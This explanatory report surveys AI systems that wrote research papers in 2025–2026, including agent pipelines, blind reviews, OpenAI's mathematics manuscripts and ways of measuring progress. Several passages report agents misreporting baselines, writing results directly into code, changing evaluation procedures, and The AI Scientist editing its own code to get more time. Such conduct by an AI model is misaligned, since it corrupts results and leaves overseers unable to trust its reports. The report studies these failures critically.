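In 2026, AI agents in two projects alone researched and wrote more than 1,100 papers. We can infer little about the papers' quality from their number. The best-known test of the quality of AI-generated papers covered just three, all from Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist. Scientists reviewed them alongside human work without knowing which was which.

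### How The AI Scientist makes a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the system. It runs on commercial models that other companies had already trained, and the team did not train any of them to write papers. In the newer of its two versions, OpenAI's o3 comes up with ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o inspects the figures, and a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the manuscript. *Scientific American* describes the team's contribution as the pipeline that connects the models.

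The older version starts from working code that a person supplies, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The newer version writes its own code. A person gives it only a broad area, and it then works through four phases:

1. It builds an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. It searches Semantic Scholar and the web for related papers, and drops any idea that is too similar to one of them.
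2. It runs the experiments, takes notes on the results and plots them.
3. It writes the paper into a blank LaTeX template, using its notes and plots. It also looks for works to cite over 20 rounds of searching, and writes down a reason for including each one. A model that can read images checks that the captions fit the figures.
4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

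The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

The system runs its experiments as a tree search, in which it tries many versions of a program and builds on the best ones. If a version crashes or produces an unreadable plot, the system labels it buggy and may try to repair it later. If a version works, the system may write several improvements to it, then improvements to those. GPT-4o decides which working versions look most promising, based on their results, how training went and the quality of the plots.

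The search has four stages. The system gets a basic version running, tunes the hyperparameters until training is stable on at least two datasets, carries out the main experiments, and then runs ablations. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best version so far, and the next stage starts from there. Each experiment can run for at most an hour.

In one run, the system tested whether a neural network relies less on shortcuts if some of its parameters learn more slowly. It began with handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the digit, so a network could score well by learning colours instead of shapes. In later versions, the system adjusted how much it slowed the learning, added pictures of faces and birds, and fixed a crash. In one version, it rebalanced the data because some combinations of colour and digit had no examples. In the ablations, it varied details such as the length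 of a warm-up period.

Published papers leave out nearly all of these crashes and repairs. The AI Scientist can manage without having studied other researchers' mistakes, because it can run a program, read the error message and try again.

Picking the best version at every stage also favours results that are good by chance, so the system repeats some experiments with different random seeds and reports the average and the spread. Trehan and Chopra's agents skipped this step in FrozenLake.

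### Three papers under blind review

The test took place at an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which dealt with the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that hadn't worked. The team gave The AI Scientist this theme, let it generate ideas, experiments and papers, and submitted three of the papers with the prior agreement of the workshop's organisers and ICLR's leaders. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated.

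One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. According to Sakana AI (2026), it scored higher than 55% of the papers written by people. The organisers said that in all likelihood they would have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because it had decided in advance to withdraw every submission after the reviews. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

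The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%. If three submissions each have a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none will get in about 22% of the time. Three papers are therefore too few to tell whether the AI Scientist's papers were about as good as a typical submission or clearly worse. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and judged that one was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

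People did not change the ideas, code or text, but they selected the most promising outputs at every stage. The final three papers had to have an idea that suited the workshop, code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have written the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. This is true, but it doesn't show how often the system writes a paper this good.

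The check on the code matters most because people used it to remove, before review, a kind of error that reviewers tend to miss. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures. The others include underdeveloped ideas, weak methods, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures, and reviewers can catch many of these from the text.

The workshop's focus on negative results may also have helped, since few venues are as open to them and a system whose ideas often fail has many to report.

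### What made the papers better

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models ranging from GPT-4 to 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had the automated reviewer score the papers. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper, up to about 30. Even then, the average score was roughly 4 out of 10, below the 6.33 that human reviewers gave the best workshop paper.

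Running more experiments gives the system more results to choose from and more chances to repair its code. The models don't learn anything new when the search gets longer, so the effect can't come from research-writing data.

The effect of newer models is harder to explain. Their developers had probably trained them on more scientific papers, but also on more code and reasoning problems, so the comparison can't rule out that papers helped. It does show that general progress in models was enough to improve the output, without training specifically for writing papers.

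Some of the improvement may be in style, because the automated reviewer was an OpenAI model, o4-mini, and AI reviewers tend to give higher scores to text that another model has rephrased. The automated reviewer's decisions agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as people agree with each other, but the team tested this on submissions to ICLR, not on papers by The AI Scientist.

Experts preferred papers written by CycleResearcher, which was trained on papers and review scores, to those written by the first version of The AI Scientist. But CycleResearcher's results were invented, and only The AI Scientist had real results to submit for review.

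### How much people helped Carl and Zochi

Two start-ups also announced accepted papers in 2025. Autoscience reported that workshops at ICLR had accepted papers by its system, Carl. Intology's system, Zochi, had workshop papers accepted too, and then got one into the main conference of ACL, the leading venue for language technology. The table compares what people did, by the developers' own accounts:

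| | During the research | Before submission | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Set the theme and filtered the outputs at each stage | Checked the code and formatting, changed nothing | One of three papers scored above a workshop's threshold |
| Carl | Told the system at certain points to continue or stop, and copied text from models it could not reach by itself | Corrected citations and formatting | Workshop acceptance |
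| Zochi | Set the area | Made the figures, formatted citations, fixed small errors, and verified the results and code | Main-conference acceptance |

During the research, Carl and The AI Scientist both needed people to decide which projects were worth continuing. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, Zochi needed no such help. People gave it only the area of "novel jailbreaking methods". It chose to study attacks spread over several messages, designed a method, ran all the experiments and wrote the text.

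ACL was much harder to get into than a workshop. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700, or about 20%, to the main conference. The senior reviewer gave Zochi's paper a score of 4, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

Intology calls this an independent success, but people did more for this paper than for The AI Scientist's. They reviewed it internally several times and wrote the replies to the reviewers without Zochi's help. Such replies often lead reviewers to change their scores. An earlier version had also been reviewed at a workshop, and the comments may have shown where it needed work.

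The topic also suited an AI system. A program can count how often a jailbreak succeeds, so Zochi could test each change quickly. Trehan and Chopra's only successful paper was also about jailbreaks.

Intology submitted a single paper, which it considered valuable enough to publish. The paper's acceptance is good evidence that an AI system can do research of this quality when people choose the paper and check it. It only weakly supports Intology's description of Zochi as the first "PhD-level agent", because a PhD student has to do such research repeatedly and usually has to find the errors too.

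### 166 papers in 17 days

A few selected papers can't show what a system usually produces, so in *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) at the company Analemma kept everything that their Fully Automated Research System produced in its first public run. The system wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in AI. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which presents a visual tool for overseeing such systems, reports that the run began on 12 February 2026 and lasted more than 417 hours, or about two and a half hours per paper. FARS had 160 data-centre chips, so if it kept all of them busy, each paper took about 400 chip-hours.

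The developers gave FARS nine suggested topics and encouraged it to explore beyond them. Nobody intervened in a project once it was under way. Four groups of agents worked on each paper:

- The ideation agents read the literature, look for gaps and write a proposal around one hypothesis. One agent attacks weak ideas early, and another accepts, rejects or returns the proposal.
- The planning agent breaks the proposal into a fixed list of tasks, from installing software and running baselines to the main experiments and the analysis.
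- The experiment agents carry out the tasks one at a time and save the results in a set place.
- The writing agents turn the results into a paper.

Tang and colleagues designed FARS's planning and experiment stages to address two known weaknesses of models. Models tend to attempt a long project all at once without enough reasoning about each part, and they often declare a task complete after a shallow attempt. FARS therefore gives an agent one task at a time, and a separate reviewing agent must approve its plan before it starts. Afterwards, the agent assesses its own work and an ordinary program checks that the output is complete.

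A program can detect missing work by checking that a results file exists and has the right fields, but it can't determine whether the numbers come from a fair comparison.

After the main experiments, FARS also evaluates whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If it doesn't, FARS skips further analysis and can write up the negative result, which human researchers often leave unpublished. Like The AI Scientist's search tree, the FARS archive includes code, logs and plans as well as papers.

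If a proposal repeatedly fails the quality check, FARS is designed to eventually go ahead with the best available draft, so some weak ideas get through.

Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, rating soundness, presentation and contribution. Tang and colleagues conclude that FARS can produce papers worth reviewing and occasionally strong ones. The recurring problems were overly narrow experiments, flawed methods and breaches of integrity. These reviews are better evidence about typical output than the workshop test because they cover most of what the system wrote. They are less independent, though, because two of the six people who developed FARS are listed as reviewers. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers.

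The reviews took more than fifty volunteers 23 days, from 21 March to 12 April. FARS had written all the papers, including the 26 that nobody reviewed, in only about 17 days.

### Two rejections from a journal

FARS did worse outside its own field. HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革* describes two AI-written papers that the engineering journal *IEEE Access* rejected.

A person used chatbots to produce the first paper one section at a time, with more than 20 prompts, and switched to another chatbot when one refused. The paper looked convincing, but the journal's automatic checks found references that were invented or could not be verified. When the person asked Google's Gemini to check the paper, it reported seven invented references.

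FARS wrote the other paper. The assigned topic was using language models to model optical solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel. FARS wrote a detailed proposal in 21 minutes and finished the paper within a day. The journal objected that most of the references were preprints. The figures also contained random dots and lines with meaningless labels.

FARS avoided the chatbots' worst mistake but cited too many papers that had not been peer reviewed, probably because its agents search open-access papers. AI researchers often cite preprints, so a system built for AI research can do the same, but the convention is different in engineering journals. Training or instructions based on the right field's papers might help here, because the convention FARS missed is visible in every published paper in the field.

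### 936 studies by agents

The largest experiment so far took place on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 35 laboratories, some linked to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich, ran 936 agents there. Each agent typically led one study from the literature review to publication, according to Times Higher Education. The agents also set up 229 chat rooms, where they exchanged about 9,500 messages, shared code and criticised each other's plans.

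People chose the broad themes, the models and the budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, so they worked close to the own-question level of autonomy. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories reported their own involvement and nobody fully verified it, so it is uncertain how close the agents came to that level. All the research was computational, on subjects such as training language models after pretraining and interpreting what happens inside them.

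The organisers then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people. Two AI models scored them without being told who had written which. The scores out of 10 appear in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, and the shares in the last row come from Times Higher Education:

| | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
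|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |
| Introduced a new method, concept or problem | 20% | 89% |

The high scores for rigour are the least trustworthy part of the table, because a paper's text doesn't show whether the code works. The organisers found that when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overlooked errors in the code and overstated results that showed no effect.

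In 156 cases, checking an important criticism involved rerunning the code and comparing the data, and this reversed the main conclusion in 77 of them. Somebody had already raised a serious objection in these cases, so it doesn't follow that half of all the agents' papers were wrong. But a paper can score highly for rigour and still contain such an error. The human preprints may contain such errors too, and the agents did find substantial mistakes in some published human work.

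Human authors also get no credit in this comparison for knowing what to leave out. AI agents can describe every control and setting with almost no effort, and a judge may reward the extra detail, while a human author with a page limit has to choose what to include.

People were more than four times as likely as the AI systems to introduce something new, yet their average novelty score was only 0.40 points higher. The difference in scores may be small because AI reviewers tend to neglect novelty, or because a small variation on a benchmark can be new in the narrow sense that nobody has tried it before.

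Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. This may partly reflect their budgets, because small models are cheap to experiment on. Si and colleagues' model also settled on simple ideas, and in both cases picking an easy study was the safest way to finish one. The agents also preferred to cite work from their own group, which could further narrow the range of topics.

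The organisers expect stronger models to make fewer errors in code and execution, but they think original questions and lasting conclusions depend on people.

#### The agents' own journal

In the last week, one laboratory launched the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewing agents had access to the code and data as well as the manuscript, and could rerun the experiments. With this access, they caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The editing agent kept a public log of its mistakes.

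Public corrections were common across the platform. One agent withdrew its main finding in a chat room before publishing, with the words "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". In some chat rooms, agents reported negative findings as often as positive ones.

The models may have picked up these habits from the laboratories' instructions or from each other's messages, so the habits are not necessarily evidence of scientific honesty. Whether they work matters more than where they came from. The organisers acknowledge that talking to each other was not enough to make the agents rigorous. The corrections that changed conclusions came largely from running code.

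The organisers have published the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and messages. This archive is far larger than ScholaWrite and includes the objections, failed experiments and withdrawn claims that finished papers leave out. It could become valuable process data, but a model trained on it would learn to work the way AI agents do, and they tend to choose small and familiar questions.

### When the checks go beyond the text

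Other results from 2026 show how much a system's apparent success depends on what the judges can see. Fujimura's agent completed all five of its final runs with no research input from people, and Fujimura reported every run rather than selecting the best papers. A model from a different company reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. AI reviewers outside the system then judged the papers to be at or near workshop level, but they read only the papers.

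*Into the Unknown* (2026) applied a much stricter test. Nine agents produced 135 submissions on open research problems from 15 papers. To count as valid, a submission had to pass every check in three groups, one of which covered research integrity. None passed them all, and most failed on integrity. For example, 15 submissions misreported the results of the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. Two contained results that were written directly into the code instead of computed.

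The newest models came closer. When passing 90% of the checks in a group counted as passing the group, GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of its 15 submissions and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 4, while no other agent completed more than one. Three open-weight models accounted for 12 of the 15 misreported baselines and failed the literature and originality requirements in 34 of 45 submissions, compared with 29 of 90 for the commercial models. Rejecting a paper for one failed check is harsh, and many human papers might also fail under this rule. But at least some of these failures were serious, because a misreported baseline can overturn a paper's main claim.

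Human experts reached a similar verdict in a smaller study. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes how a Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions of two AI papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could neither have trained on the papers nor found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

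The team spent more than a hundred hours studying the logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course after that. Both finished hours early with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

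The agents had also run AI reviews of their own drafts, which raised many of the problems that the experts later found. In response, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. A new experiment would have answered the criticism better, and there was time and money for one. GPT-6 Astra also mostly adds caveats when asked to prepare a paragraph for peer review.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months working on the same question and may have preferred their own approach. The logs are stronger evidence than the rejections because they record abandoned directions and unspent budgets, which don't depend on anyone's preferences.

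*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) is a broader study, with 70 research campaigns that combined five tasks with 14 pairings of a model and the software around it. Some of its agents changed the evaluation procedure in experiments on fine-tuning language models. The first version of The AI Scientist had similarly edited its own code to get more time. A paper about such a run could describe the final code accurately and still mislead readers who assume the test stayed the same throughout.

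When scores on the fine-tuning task improved, the gains came from rebuilding and combining known techniques, and none came from a new mechanism. Such improvements can still be useful, and most of the strong submissions in TasteVal were of the same kind.

*The Agentic Scientist* recommends, for now, using autonomous runs to explore many directions cheaply and having people guide the promising ones until the results are solid. People also have to define the task, the tests and the standard for each stage in advance, because agents may exploit anything the instructions leave open.

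## What do the AI-written mathematics papers of 2026 show?

Code errors that readers can't see spoil many AI-written papers. Much less is hidden from readers of a mathematics paper, because the argument on the page is the result. If every step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, so readers can check it without a laboratory or a dataset.

Answers in mathematics are right or wrong, which also helps with training. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that this lets models learn from their mistakes. A developer can reward a correct proof in much the same way as working code.

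### What a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and theorems it has already accepted.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are m + m and n + n, the author gives m + n as the k for their sum, and Lean checks that (m + m) + (n + n) equals (m + n) + (m + n). Most human readers would skip this step, but a Lean proof must include it.

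Lean can't check whether a definition means what the author intended. If the author accidentally defined every whole number as even, Lean would still accept a theorem about even numbers that used this definition, although the theorem would be worthless. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

When a paper accompanies a Lean proof, someone also has to check that the two match. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof as its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have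 found two different proofs. A theorem can therefore be verified in Lean while the paper about it contains an argument that no computer has checked.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and organized into 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

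Two of the results give an idea of the level:

- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The manuscript proves that telling puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from those where almost none can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists it among the results with a Lean proof.
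- **A weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.** The manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude only a region that gets thinner and thinner further up the complex plane.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt given to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI had used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

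The three-hour average seems to cover only the successful attempts. If the failures took equally long, OpenAI would have used about 32 hours of such computing for each published group of results. That is still very little for a problem experts had worked on for decades.

People had done more of the writing two months earlier, when they and the model together prepared the manuscripts for the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model then formalised every argument in Lean. In October, the model wrote far more papers with less help, but OpenAI published many of them without a Lean proof.

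### What people still did

OpenAI's team put together the sets of unsolved problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. Some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

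OpenAI also selected the results it considered significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out, so 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate. People edited the zeta manuscript to make it easier to read, and that result was one of the few that did not follow the standard procedure.

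When the system is given a problem, it does both the research and the writing, so it works at the assigned-question level of autonomy. Selecting the results afterwards doesn't change this, because the selection didn't help the model find or write any proof. If the model posed some of the problems itself, it came closer to the own-question level on those.

But a conjecture is an unusually well-specified task, because it fixes in advance what counts as success. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent could replace a planned method with a simpler one and still produce a plausible paper. If a model proves an easier theorem instead, Lean won't accept the result as a proof of the original one.

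Most mathematicians who use AI give it a smaller role. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints on arXiv in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

### Corrections and withdrawals

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (11 October 2026) and Infobae (29 November). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code at the release, which is 34% of 372. The percentages may differ because OpenAI added more Lean proofs within days, or because the two counts define a result differently.

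OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, leaving 719. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

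Only three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn. thezvi argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more. This is a good argument for the famous problems, which attract many readers, but a weaker one for the rest. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field and found only seven relevant. Just one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

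Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have given readers a smaller set of results they could trust before understanding them.

### What mathematicians thought of the manuscripts

Lean doesn't check whether anyone can follow a paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

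Crediting earlier work was already a problem in the summer. In July, an OpenAI model proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom admired the proof but traced its core ideas to a 1983 paper that the manuscript did not mention, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Bloom said AI-generated proofs often have this fault. Scientific American reported that experts then found two of the most exciting August results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

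These omissions are harder to catch than invented references, because noticing a missing work takes knowledge of the field or a very thorough search. Citation may have improved somewhat by October. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other authors.

A week before the release, a group of nine mathematicians had published requests to AI companies. The group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), belongs to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and includes Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, but its members take no payment and have no power over what a company does. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. OpenAI met some of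 the requests in October:

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing closed models on advanced problems | Continued, and said that such tests are important |
| Search for earlier related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction | Promised better explanations in future releases |
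| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and the cost | Gave estimates of computing, but no model name or prompts |
| For each result, publish a summary of the model's reasoning | Published ten summaries |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
| Say how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, but did not identify the failures |
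| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page and said it was looking at alternatives |

The missing prompts matter more for judging whether the model worked autonomously than for judging whether a theorem is true. A prompt can hint at which method to try, and with enough hints the model would be doing less of the research. thezvi quotes only one line, which tells the model to produce a full solution even if the problem is open. That line contains no mathematical help, but the rest of the prompt might. Sutherland says people should treat claims about a single agent and a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results.

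Some mathematicians objected to the approach. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned in a letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, said the day of the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics.

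For some later results, OpenAI went back to asking people to write the explanations. When its model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be, OpenAI released the model's output and invited outside experts to explain the result in their own papers. According to *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, the experts will get the academic credit and must also check whether the model credited earlier work correctly.

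### How much came from mathematical writing?

OpenAI has not disclosed what part mathematical writing played in training the model, and its post about the October release doesn't mention training data. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the date training of the new model began. Work on the Navier–Stokes problem started on 1 September, according to Diena.lt's *Dirbtinis intelektas išsprendė tai, ko nepavyko niekam*. Four days is far too short to train such a model from scratch, so OpenAI probably continued training an existing one, which had almost certainly learned from mathematics papers.

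Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. According to Diena.lt, OpenAI said it could not rule out that data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. That could include process data, such as failed approaches and half-finished arguments. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. There is no evidence that the data made a difference to the proof.

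Papers can also help a model that was not trained on them. Bloom notes that a model usually starts on a problem by trying to find and read all the related papers. An idea from the literature may therefore have entered a proof through a search made while the model was working, rather than from its training.

The October manuscripts contain many correct proofs but are hard for experts to read. Galactica, trained mostly on papers, had nearly the opposite problem, writing fluent scientific prose that was often false. One would expect the manuscripts' weaknesses if training rewarded correct proofs much more than clear explanations, but only OpenAI knows whether it did.

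### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, except those at the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. It therefore implies OpenAI's October result about zeros with real part above 7/8.

Alpöge posted a four-page note with a link to the Lean code rather than a conventional paper, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). The code has about 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

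The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, certified the proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate checkers then verified the proof.

Claude had more human direction than OpenAI's model did on most of its problems. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Some of the mathematics was beyond Alpöge's expertise. Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

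Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof, and he plans to write a proper explanation later. Brian Conrad, whose former student Alessandro Masullo has an unfinished proof of his own, criticised Alpöge for releasing the proof without fully understanding it. Other researchers are already trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the proof, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

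## How can progress on end-to-end research writing be measured?

No program can certify a study of a new drug or a new way to train a neural network the way Lean can certify a proof. People instead measure AI systems' progress at producing such papers by sending the papers to human referees, scoring them with an AI reviewer, rerunning the experiments, or waiting to see whether other researchers use the results.

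### Human peer review

Human referees can judge both whether a question was worth asking and whether the answer is sound, but two groups of referees often disagree about the same paper. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, without telling the committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the 882 papers analysed (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). If both had decided at random, with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

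The committees agreed mostly on rejections. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 had a similar result, with committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

A higher bar makes the outcome more random. The 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Some disagreement is reasonable because many papers are borderline, and counting close calls as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

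The acceptance of a single AI-written paper, such as Zochi's at ACL, is therefore a poor guide to whether the system's next paper would be accepted. Larger samples give more precise estimates of a system's acceptance rate. If each of a system's papers has a 25% chance of acceptance, the share accepted out of 20 could easily be anywhere from 6% to 44%. With 200 papers, the range narrows to between 19% and 31%.

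Even 200 decisions mean little without the venue's usual acceptance rate. The workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's papers accepted 70% of submissions, so a system that got half its papers accepted would do worse than the average author there, but far better than the average author at ACL. The developer also has to submit everything the system wrote, or a random sample, because if people pick the best three papers out of a hundred, the decisions partly reflect those people's taste.

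#### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert who couldn't see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

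Human experts never saw the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected. The AI reviewers also had very different standards, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the 79 papers that an expert reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the good results. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the submissions.

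Agents4Science is more useful as a model for recording human help. Authors had to estimate AI's share of the work separately for the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. They put it at 95% or more for all four in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement, but the difference is about four papers and could be due to chance. AI did most of the work at every stage in almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

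These are also the authors' own estimates, and a share of the work is hard to interpret when a person can set the topic in one sentence. According to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, the organisers have published the submissions with their reviews and autonomy scores, so other researchers can look for better patterns.

#### Papers that their authors can't explain

Referees can no longer assume that whoever wrote a competent paper understood it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has dropped this assumption for 2027. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field.

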